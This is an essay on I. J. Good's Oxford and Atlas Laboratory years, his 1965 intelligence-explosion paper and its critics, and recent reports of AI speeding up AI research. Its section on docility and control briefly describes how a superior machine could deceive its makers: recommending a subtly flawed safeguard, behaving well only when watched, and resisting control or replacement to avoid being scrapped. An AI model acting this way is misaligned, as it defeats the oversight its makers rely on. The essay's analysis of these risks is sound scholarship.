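# I. J. Good at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, 1964 to 1967

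## Good's post at Oxford and how the paper came to be written

Irving John Good (1916–2009), known as Jack, was a British statistician who broke German ciphers during the Second World War and later became a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief to be revised as evidence comes in. Outside statistics he is best known for one paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which appeared in volume 6 of the series *Advances in Computers*, dated 1965. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity could also design machines better than itself, leading to rapid growth that he called an "intelligence explosion". The paper's first page gives his addresses as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at Chilton in Berkshire, where he held a joint research post from 1964 to 1967.

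Good earned his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, that May. He became its main statistician under Alan Turing, and later under the chess champion Hugh Alexander and the mathematician Max Newman. Much of the work was judging how strongly many small pieces of evidence together favoured one guess about a cipher setting over another. Turing added up the pieces on a logarithmic scale. Good came to call the quantity "weight of evidence" and told the statistician David Banks, in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), that it had been an obsession of his ever since. He and Turing also played Go and talked about machine intelligence and automatic chess.

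After the war Newman recruited Good to Manchester University, where he lectured in mathematics and wrote about ninety pages of notes on the electronic computer Newman's group wanted to build. In 1948 he left for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, where he spent eleven years on work he declined to discuss even in the 1990s. His curriculum vitae, Virginia Tech's *Good, Irving John* (2004), then lists the Admiralty Research Laboratory from 1959 to 1962, followed by two years as a consultant to the communications research division of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American defence research body. When he came to Oxford he was 47 and had spent all but three years of his career in government or defence work.

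### The joint fellowship

John Hammersley, a mathematician and fellow of Trinity, told Good that the college wanted to fill a research fellowship and invited him to apply. There were 123 applicants. The three-year appointment was joint with the Atlas laboratory, whose director, Jack Howlett, and deputy, Bob Churchhouse, were friends of Good's.

According to the Atlas Computer Laboratory's *Users' Handbook* (1969), the Treasury financed the laboratory, universities used its services for free, and government users paid at cost. The laboratory belonged first to the National Institute for Research in Nuclear Science, which ran open research facilities beside the closed atomic energy site at Harwell, and from 1965 to the Science Research Council. It is not clear how the laboratory and the college divided Good's salary. Good did not mention it to Banks, his curriculum vitae lists only the title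 "Senior Research Fellow", and the handbook's account of the laboratory's staff does not cover pay.

That account does give some idea of what the laboratory wanted from such people. Among its groups of operators and programmers it lists "research appointments", meaning individual researchers "not concerned with the day-to-day demands of the computing service". The handbook came out in April 1969, nearly two years after Good had left, so it describes the kind of post he held and is only indirect evidence about his own. Ian Grant, a mathematical physicist who came from the nuclear weapons establishment at Aldermaston in 1964, also held a research appointment. Quiney (2025), in *The Career and Scientific Legacy of Professor Ian Grant FRS*, reports that Grant's Atlas fellowship came with a tutorial position at Pembroke College, which involved six hours of teaching a week and carried full dining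 rights. Good was therefore not the only researcher to combine a laboratory post with a college one. He may well not have shared Grant's teaching load, since his college title was a research one and he recalled no teaching at Trinity.

The records also do not give the month in which Good started. The curriculum vitae has only "1964–67". He arrived in Virginia in July 1967, so a full three years at Oxford would have begun in the summer of 1964, but a start with the Oxford academic year that October would fit almost as well. The Bodleian Libraries in Oxford hold a file of the laboratory's 1964 correspondence, on appointments among other things, in the papers of the computer scientist Christopher Strachey. The file may give the month, but its catalogue entry does not list the people concerned.

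The laboratory appointed Strachey as a consultant from September 1962 and renewed the appointment in 1963 and 1964, according to a second catalogue entry, the Bodleian Libraries' *National Institute for Research in Nuclear Science, ATLAS Computer Laboratory, Harwell, 1962-1970*. Wikiwand's *Atlas Computer Laboratory* lists the number theorist A. O. L. Atkin and Donald Michie among the early staff and visitors. Michie had worked beside Good at Bletchley and had once persuaded him to send his first book to a publisher.

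### The Atlas computer

The laboratory existed to run one machine, the Atlas, a British supercomputer that Tom Kilburn's group at Manchester University designed with the engineering firm Ferranti. Each Atlas cost between £2 million and £3 million. Ferranti delivered three of the original model, and Chilton's was the largest. Lavington (2012), in *The Atlas story*, dates its installation to May and June 1964. Staff began running it for one shift a day on 8 October, according to Our Computer Heritage, a project on early British computers.

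The machine averaged about 350,000 instructions a second over long periods of mixed work. Lavington notes that the handful of production computers in Britain at the end of 1955 had managed about 1,000. The machine's fast memory held 48K words of 48 bits each, about 300 kilobytes, backed by magnetic drums and sixteen tape decks. A resident program called the Supervisor kept several jobs in the machine at once and switched between them so that the processor did not sit idle waiting for a tape or printer. By 1966 Howlett was reporting 2,500 jobs in a typical week and 250 registered university projects.

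Good remembered the Atlas as the fastest computer in the world for a few months, until IBM overtook it, but IBM's Stretch, which customers had from 1961, was already slightly faster on most single instructions. Bob Hopgood, who wrote compilers for both machines, nevertheless thought the Atlas faster on ordinary work that had not been tuned for Stretch. The CDC 6600, from the American newcomer Control Data Corporation, overtook both. It was about three times as fast and arrived in 1964, the year the Chilton Atlas went into service.

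Good saw little of the machine in any case. The laboratory was some 15 miles south of Oxford, along a road he considered dangerous for an inexperienced driver, and he told Banks that he visited less often than he would have liked. One day he arrived to find that somebody had taken over his office. The distance mattered less because users rarely touched the Atlas. They handed in cards or paper tape, professional operators ran the job, and the results came back on paper. Good did most of his work in college, including preparatory work on what he called a "five-year plan" for chess programming.

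### When Good wrote the paper

The 1965 paper did not come out of this arrangement, although the addresses on its first page might suggest that it did. In a note at the foot of that page, Good wrote that he had based the paper on two talks. He gave one at a conference on "biocommunications" at the Neuropsychiatric Institute of the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962, and the other in the artificial intelligence sessions of the winter meetings of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, in January 1963. He finished the first draft in April 1963, and the printed text is a "slightly amended version" of May 1964. Good thanked Mrs. Euthie Anthony of IDA for the "arduous task of typing" it.

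Details in the text agree with the note and indicate that Good was writing in the first months of 1963. He answered a remark that a speaker had made on British television in August 1962, and he quoted an estimate of the number of connections per nerve cell that he had heard at "the recent IEEE meetings".

The paper's ideas predated the talks. In 1958 or 1959, while consulting for IBM for a few weeks, Good made what he described as the first evaluation of the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's machine for learning to recognise patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. He told Banks that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb had provoked him to write the paper. He took from Hebb the idea that groups of nerve cells firing together are the elements of thought, and modified it into what he called a subassembly theory. In a 1998 speech quoted on the Chessprogramming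 wiki, he recalled writing to Turing about "resonance circuits in the brain" even earlier, in September and October 1948.

A government bibliography of about 1964 lists a paper by Good, dated May 1963, on the "subassembly theory" and an "Ultra-Intelligent Machine". This was very probably the April draft, typed and circulated a month after he finished it, since the date fits and the published paper is built around the same two subjects. The entry doesn't prove this, because Good had by then given two talks on the same material, and a written version of either could have been described in much the same way. If it was the draft, some readers could have seen the argument about two years before it was published.

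Some catalogues date volume 6 of *Advances in Computers* to 1965 and others to 1966, and citations of the paper give either year. The volume was probably dated 1965 and reached many libraries in 1966. Both dates refer to the same text, on pages 31 to 88.

The paper carries an Oxford address, but Good wrote most of it during his years with IDA. IDA's Princeton branch seems to have suited him well. His superior there, Richard Leibler, judged people by what they produced and did not care what hours they kept, and the support staff would do almost anything to free the researchers' time. Even if the fellowship had begun in the first weeks of 1964, only the slight amendments of that May would have been left to write in Oxford, and the thanks to an IDA typist suggest that he made those in America too. The Atlas at Chilton was not yet in service, so it cannot have contributed to the text.

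### A calculation on the Atlas

A better example of research that came out of the joint post is Good's study with Churchhouse, "The Riemann Hypothesis and Pseudorandom Features of the Möbius Sequence", which *Mathematics of Computation* published in 1968. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. One way of stating it uses the Möbius function, written μ(n). If the square of a prime divides n, μ(n) is 0. Otherwise μ(n) is +1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when the number is odd. For example, μ(6) = +1 because 6 = 2 × 3, μ(30) = −1 because 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, and μ(12) = 0 because 12 is divisible by 4, which is 2².

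M(N) is the sum of the Möbius function's values from 1 to N. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that M(N) grows no faster than N raised to the power ½ + ε, for every positive ε. If heads counts as +1 and tails as −1, the total after N tosses of a fair coin is typically about √N away from zero. The hypothesis therefore amounts to saying that the function's plus and minus ones cancel about as well as those of a fair coin, although nothing about them is random.

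Good and Churchhouse tested statistically whether the Möbius function μ(n) behaves like a random sequence. They computed μ(n) on the Atlas for n up to 33 million and looked at its sums over blocks of consecutive numbers. About 61% of whole numbers, a proportion of 6/π², have no square factor, so a random sequence with the same share of zeros would have a variance of 6/π² per term. The sum over a block of length N should then follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance 6N/π². For a block of 1,000 numbers, the variance is about 608 and the typical distance from zero is about 25. The Möbius values behaved much as this model predicts.

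From there they went on to a bolder conjecture. For sums of random terms there is a theorem, the law of the iterated logarithm, that fixes how far the total will stray in the long run. If each term has variance σ², the total keeps returning to the neighbourhood of √(2σ² N log log N) and in the end does not go beyond it by any fixed percentage. Putting in σ² = 6/π² gives

lim sup M(N) / √(N log log N) = √12 / π ≈ 1.10.

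If this is right, M(N)/√N has no upper limit, so no constant k keeps M(N) within k√N of zero for every N. The nineteenth-century mathematician Franz Mertens had conjectured that k = 1 was enough. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved his conjecture in 1985, which fits what Good and Churchhouse expected but doesn't rule out every larger k.

The Atlas could not test the conjecture directly, and no faster machine could do so by the same method. The factor √(log log N) is about 1.7 when N is 33 million and only 2.3 when N has a hundred digits. Over any range a computer can cover, a ratio that grows without limit at this rate looks much like one that stays bounded. Support for the conjecture came from the block sums and from the analogy.

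### Leaving for Virginia

Outside the college and the laboratory, Good sat on the founding steering committee of the British society for Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour in 1965. He spent part of 1966 as a visiting professor in Melbourne, and in 1967 he evaluated Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence for the Science Research Council. He also advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Most or all of that work must date from this period, because the film came out in 1968 and Banks printed a photograph of Good at the Borehamwood studios during its production. Cox (2013), in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* entry *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, instead places the work "much later" than the Oxford years.

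Good gave practical reasons for leaving. As the three years were running out, the Virginia Polytechnic Institute, in the small town of Blacksburg, invited him to join. He accepted on condition that his pay doubled and that he would not have to teach, though the rise came to 67%. He had not much liked lecturing at Manchester, and he thought teaching could easily take up all of a conscientious teacher's research time.

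Cox, an eminent British statistician who drew partly on personal knowledge, gave a less cheerful account. He wrote that the atmosphere at Trinity "did not appeal" to Good, and that the British university world of the time ought to have had room for such a man "but sadly it did not". He called Good a loner who had nevertheless thrived in the close company of Bletchley Park. The two accounts are compatible, since Good's fixed-term post was ending and nothing in his recollections suggests that he wanted to stay at Trinity. He bore no grudge over the lost office, though, and stayed friends with Howlett and Churchhouse. Cox also thought Good's view of probability as personal belief was too far from the British mainstream of those years for his colleagues to absorb easily, and it gained wide acceptance only a decade or two later.

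Good reached Blacksburg in the seventh hour of 7 July 1967 and moved into apartment 7 of block 7, a coincidence he enjoyed recounting. His post, a research professorship of statistics, carried no formal duties as far as Cox could tell, and for a time he was reputedly one of the two best-paid academics at the university. The university made him a University Distinguished Professor in 1969. He retired in 1994, after the administration asked him to start giving regular courses, and lived in Blacksburg until his death in 2009.

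## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine as able as an ordinary person at every task would not meet this definition, nor would a program that beat every chess grandmaster but could do nothing else. Even a machine that matched the best living expert in every field would fall short, because it would have to far surpass them all.

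Good went from the definition to the explosion in a single sentence. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

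Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to stay under control.

Step 3 depends on how demanding the definition is. A machine that only equalled the average person could not design a computer, because the average person can't. A machine that far surpasses every engineer can improve on their best work, which includes the machine itself if engineers designed it. But a more demanding definition makes step 1 harder to establish.

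Good wrote that the machine "could" design better machines, which leaves open whether it would. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want a successor to put it out of a job. He replied that even such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Good cited three of his own earlier pieces for the idea of an intelligence explosion. The first was his 1951 review of a book by Douglas Hartree, a British pioneer of computing. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, described the review as hinting at the idea. The timeline itself dates the full idea to 1959.

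In 1959 IBM printed Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture he had given for one of its laboratories on 17 December 1958. Most of it concerns Rosenblatt's Perceptron and the structure of the brain, but at the end Good argued that once somebody had designed a machine that was "good enough", perhaps at a cost of $100 million, it could design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur", machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

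He also thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared a "critical size". If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. Good therefore valued contemporary attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because he expected this work to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

The third piece was a 1962 essay, "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence". Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes its central passage. Good proposed starting with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably then build one that matched a human baby, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would give them a baby Newton or better. They could educate this machine, teach it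 how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or $500 million give or take a factor of ten.

Others had had similar ideas. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a "critical size" of complexity below which a machine could only make machines simpler than itself. Above it, the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable. Good used the same two terms in his 1959 report, though it isn't clear whether he knew of the lectures, and both men may have borrowed them from nuclear physics. Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers".

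The idea therefore predates the 1965 paper, which added the name, the definition of an ultraintelligent machine and replies to objections. In 1962 Good had predicted "an explosive development in science", with machines solving one hard problem after another. In 1965 he predicted instead that intelligence itself would grow explosively, and that the progress in science would follow from that.

### Whether a machine can match a mind

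Step 1 faced an objection from J. R. Lucas, a philosopher who was also at Oxford. He had argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no machine could be an adequate model of the human mind. He relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G that amounts to "the system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, G would be false, so a sound system cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

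Lucas held that every machine is a formal system in physical form, so for each consistent machine there is a truth that it can never produce but that a person, standing outside the system, can see. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human.

Good first replied in *New Scientist* in 1965, but made a mistake about how finite memory would limit a computer. He tried again in *Human and Machine Logic* (1967), a four-page note in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* that he signed from Trinity and Chilton. Unlike the 1965 paper, the note belongs to his Oxford years.

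Good's main point was that Gödel's recipe for writing G, the statement that the original program F cannot prove, is mechanical. A person can follow the recipe, but a second computer programmed with it can do so too, and could "put the human operator out of [a] job". Adding G to F's axioms produces a stronger system with its own unprovable statement, and the computer can apply the recipe again. A single program can print the whole infinite series of these statements.

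That program is also a formal system, so it too has a Gödel statement, and the contest continues past infinity. Mathematicians number these further steps with the transfinite ordinals, which continue after all the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually 2ω and beyond. The contest is now over whether the person or the machine can count further. Good accepted that "creative" was a natural word for this kind of counting, but he believed that a sufficiently well-written program could go as far as any human. Anyone who thought people could always improve on a given program had no case until they said how, and a programmer could then build in the improvement.

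In a rejoinder first published in the 1960s, Lucas (2003) claimed mainly that minds differ from machines, rather than that they beat them. He called minds "not effortlessly superior, but incontrovertibly unequal". Good's reply removes the fixed advantage that Lucas's argument seemed to give people, though it doesn't prove that a program can keep up with every person. The person's side of the contest is also difficult, because someone who looks at F can conclude that G is true only after establishing that F is consistent. That could be beyond anyone if F is complex enough to model a mind.

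The dispute matters less to the intelligence explosion than to the philosophy of mind. A machine that could not recognise its own Gödel statement would strictly fail Good's definition, which covers "all" intellectual activities, but it might still design computers far better than any engineer, which is all that steps 3 and 4 require. Lucas himself allowed that people might one day create something from silicon that had a mind of its own.

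### Whether it is worth building

B. V. Bowden, who had worked in the early British computer industry, made a more practical objection on British television in August 1962. He said there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought Bowden had overlooked the explosion, because it seemed "fairly probable" that at double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent.

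Good gave no calculation for the doubling. Three years earlier he had thought a small percentage increase would be enough to get from a baby to a baby Newton, and he did not explain why his estimate had grown. The best support for either figure is that Newton's brain cannot have used much more material than anybody else's, which suggests that small differences in construction can produce great differences in ability. But Good's definition requires a machine far beyond Newton, and there is no brain of that kind from which to estimate the cost.

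Bowden's comparison has a weakness whatever the figure, because each human expert takes some twenty years to raise and educate, while a trained machine can be copied. Good had also written in 1959 that electronic parts might soon work a million times as fast as nerve cells. A machine of merely human ability could be worth its price for these reasons alone.

### Whether improvement becomes an explosion

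Good gave no argument for step 4 beyond the word "unquestionably". Even if every machine does design a better one, the result depends on how much better each one is. If the first improvement adds 1 unit of intelligence, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, the gains never total more than 2. If each machine is instead 10% better than the last, intelligence doubles about every seven generations and grows without limit. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, intelligence also grows without limit, but too slowly to be called an explosion.

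| Gain in each generation, starting from a level of 1 | Level after 10 generations | Level after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 ... | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 10% of the current level | 2.6 | 13,781 |

After ten generations the series that will explode ranks last, so early results are a poor guide to which pattern holds. The time each generation takes matters too. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years, in theory. If each takes twice as long as the one before, even a steady 10% gain per generation soon amounts to very little per year.

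The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in 2010. He distinguished AI, which is at the human level, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises were that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. Chalmers also stated an assumption that Good had left out, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems (the third row of the table). In its defence, he argued that the gap in ability between Turing and an average person was small in the scheme of things, yet Turing helped to design the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

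David Thorstad, another philosopher, does not think this is enough. Turing's example shows that a modest advantage once produced a large result, but it is little help in judging whether the fiftieth generation of machines would find improvements as easily as the first. Thorstad argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that most of the evidence is against it. Good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in areas such as chess.

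The chip figures can also support the argument for an intelligence explosion. The 18-fold rise took place over some twenty doublings, so each doubling needed about 15% more researchers than the one before. Human research teams struggle to grow at that rate indefinitely. But if the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and each doubling had doubled their number, the number of researchers would have grown much faster than the number needed, and the doublings would have sped up. It is uncertain whether this applies to intelligence, because doubling the hardware may not double the useful research.

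The chess example is weaker than it looks because its result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, and a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers's argument also needs a scale, but there is no agreed unit for measuring whether one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, so it is hard to say what "proportionate" means. Step 4 is possible, and Thorstad has not refuted it, but Good's "unquestionably" was far too strong.

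### The forecast

Good predicted several times when intelligent machines would arrive, and Muehlhauser collected the predictions. In the IBM report he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it arrived within a century at all, would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. He thought it "odds on" that it would arrive within the century. In the 1962 essay he gave the date as 1978. In the 1965 paper he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he estimated 1994, give or take ten years.

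No ultraintelligent machine had been built by the end of the twentieth century. Computers could by then beat the world chess champion, but none could hold an ordinary conversation. Good had been more hopeful than most of his profession. He had allowed 35 years for an ultraintelligent machine, a much harder goal than matching human intelligence. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which his old colleague Michie reported, 27% expected machines of adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

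Good's failed forecast shows that he underestimated the difficulty of step 1. It isn't evidence against the later steps, which concern what happens once the machine exists.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies have started to publish evidence on the later steps. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measure of how much of the company's AI research its AI does. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy. Claude studied how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's share on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude led about 26% of the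 work, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, and none was fully autonomous.

Two months later, METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, and scores on a combined index of benchmarks have since risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

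Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Readers cannot retrace all of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

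These findings bear most directly on step 3. Machines that do not meet Good's definition are already helping to design better machines, so the feedback began before ultraintelligence. In this respect, Good's 1959 wording, a machine "good enough" to work on its successor, fits events better than his 1965 definition. He also expected that people and computers working in very close partnership would achieve the most until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, which is a fair description of the 90% of Anthropic's research that people and Claude do together.

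Step 4 requires the acceleration to continue, and the evidence for that is thinner. If the rate of progress doubles once and then stays constant, growth is faster but there is no explosion. The rate might stay constant partly because AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, has argued that work other than coding limits what faster coding can add. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and each project needs both in fixed proportions. Coding ten times as fast then raises output by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and even instant coding could only double it.

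That ceiling disappears if AI takes over the other half as well. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could.

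## Survival, control and the value of the machine

Good began the 1965 paper with a one-sentence paragraph: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Two pages later he called the machine the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also put an enormous value on it but admitted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that it could do as much harm as good.

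People who quote the paper often leave these parts out. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends its quotation with a full stop after "ever make", where Good wrote a comma and then a condition. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on the dangers of AI, complains that quotations almost always omit both the opening sentence and the condition.

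### What humanity needed saving from

Good did not explain the opening sentence. He came closest when he remarked that the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". The obvious readings are disease and war. Barrat suggests the nuclear arms race and pollution, and mentions the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy as background. The missile crisis fits well, since it was in October 1962, the month of Good's talk in Los Angeles, but Kennedy died seven months after Good finished the first draft.

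The claim is that people were in grave danger without the machine and that the machine would reduce the danger. The second part is more convincing for disease than for war. A cleverer researcher can cure an illness that nobody yet understands, but the governments of 1962 already knew how to avoid a nuclear war. Their difficulty was that they did not trust each other. In his 1962 essay, which Barrat quotes, Good wrote that the machines would make "useful political and economic suggestions", but somebody would have to accept them. Good thought the suggestions would be needed partly to solve problems the machines would cause. He expected overpopulation once disease had gone, and unemployment once the main machines had designed efficient "low-grade robots".

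### The docility condition

Good's condition holds only if the machine knows a method that would control it, describes the method honestly and lets people apply it. A machine that does all this is already obedient in the way that matters most. A disobedient machine could keep quiet, or recommend a safeguard with a flaw that only it was clever enough to notice. Read strictly, the condition is close to circular, because people can learn to control the machine only if it is already under control.

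Good's phrase "docile enough" also allows a more generous reading. A machine might cooperate for a while, perhaps when it was new and its makers were still teaching it, and they could use that time to get lasting safeguards out of it. Using temporary obedience to obtain permanent control is not circular. The makers would not have to trust everything the machine told them, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A person who could never find the two prime factors of a 300-digit number can confirm them by having a computer multiply them together. It is much less clear that anyone could check a method for controlling a superior mind so conclusively. The method would also have to work on the machine's successors, which on Good's argument would soon be far more capable than the original.

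Neither reading explains how the machine would become docile in the first place. Good expected it to learn through positive and negative reinforcement, so teaching it would resemble teaching a child. But teachers can reward or punish only the behaviour they see, so a clever machine could learn to behave well only when it is watched.

In his 1959 IBM report, Good had written that the explosion could lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". Choosing the aim beforehand avoids the circularity of asking the machine for help afterwards. But people would still have to decide what counts as serving human beings when human beings disagree, and then get that aim into a machine that learns for itself, and Good offered no method for either task.

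A machine with the 1959 aim would probably meet the 1965 condition too, since telling people how to control it would serve them. But a machine could meet the 1965 condition without having the 1959 aim, because a docile machine obeys whoever is in charge of it, and that person may not care about humanity's interests.

### Pricing the machine in keyneses

Good wanted to know how much it would be reasonable to spend on an ultraintelligent machine. He cited an estimate by Carter that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, roughly three times Britain's annual output at the time, and used this sum as a unit. He thought the machine would be worth far more than one Keynes. Since it would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", he thought it might not be extravagant to value it at a megakeynes, or a million times as much. This comes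 to £100,000 million million, well over 100,000 years of the whole world's output in the early 1960s.

Good suggested that with a hundred billion dollars, a little over a third of a keynes at the exchange rate of the day, engineers might be able to simulate every neuron in a brain at ten dollars each. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a millikeynes (£100 million, or about $280 million), and joked that even this might be hard to raise without first building the machine. A millikeynes would have bought about forty Atlas computers, but it was only about 1/360 of the price of the simulated brain.

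Spending a millikeynes for a chance p of gaining a megakeynes breaks even when

p × 1,000,000 keynes = 0.001 keynes, so p = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

Good gave a figure for the chance of success that would justify the money, but it is garbled in an online transcription of the paper, which has "108" followed by a typist's note to check the superscript. A probability cannot be greater than 1, so a minus sign must be missing, and the original was most likely 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. That would be ten times the break-even chance, a small margin of safety. However, the 8 might also be a misreading.

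The division is correct, but it leaves out any loss greater than the millikeynes, even though Good had just written that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain. Suppose that a finished machine does a megakeynes of good with probability q, and otherwise does a megakeynes of harm. Its average value is then (2q − 1) megakeynes, and the break-even chance of finishing it is 10⁻⁹ / (2q − 1).

| Chance that a finished machine turns out well | Chance of finishing it needed to justify a millikeynes |
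|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in a billion |
| 75% | 2 in a billion |
| 60% | 5 in a billion |
| 51% | 50 in a billion |
| 50% or less | No chance is high enough |

If extinction is as great a loss as the machine's benefits are a gain, the project looks like an extraordinary bargain as long as the chance that people can control the machine is at least 51%. At 50% the project is a waste of money, and below that a better chance of building the machine makes the project worse. The price therefore hardly matters to the decision, which depends almost entirely on whether people can control the machine. The threshold rises above 50% if extinction is a greater loss than the benefits are a gain, and reaches 90% if the loss is nine times the gain.

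Good's opening sentence could justify building the machine despite the risk. If humanity is likely to die out without the machine, a catastrophe would take away only the time people had left, and even a poor chance of a good outcome may be worth taking. On this view, people should build the machine if it gives them a better chance of surviving than they would have without it.

But that argument supports building the machine at some point, and Good wrote "early". Suppose the yearly risk of a fatal war is 1% and a machine built today has a 50% chance of turning out well and ending the danger. Waiting a year is worthwhile if the extra work on control raises that chance above about 50.5%. So a serious danger from war doesn't justify haste unless further work would improve control very slowly or somebody else would build the machine in the meantime.

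### Pain, obsolescence and redundancy

Good also raised the possibility that the human race would "become redundant". People could survive, healthy and well supplied, but machines could do everything better than they could. His sum does not account for this outcome, which is neither extinction nor clearly a success.

He also asked whether the machine could feel pain, especially if its artificial neurons were chemical, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete. He had already written about the first question in a 29-page chapter, "The Mind-Body Problem, or Could an Android Feel Pain?" It came out in 1962, but *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (Good, 2003) dates it to March 1960.

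An intelligence explosion makes the question about dismantling more pressing, because every machine soon becomes obsolete. If such machines can suffer or have an interest in continuing to exist, the explosion would produce a succession of machines with a claim to be kept running. Rapid obsolescence also makes control harder. A machine that expects its makers to scrap it has a reason not to be docile, but a promise to keep it running would take away one of their safeguards. Good did not try to answer these questions. He expected people to fear and respect the machines, "and perhaps even" love them, and wrote that such remarks seemed to him "very real and urgent".

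### *The Human Preserve* and *2001*

In May 1964, the month he amended the paper, Good spoke at a symposium on extraterrestrial life held by the Institute of Biology and the British Interplanetary Society. The talk, "The Human Preserve", appeared that year in the journal of the Royal Naval Scientific Service and in 1965 in the society's magazine *Spaceflight*. Good presented the idea to a wider audience in June 1965 with "Life Outside the Earth", in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*, and returned to it in articles from 1968 and 1969.

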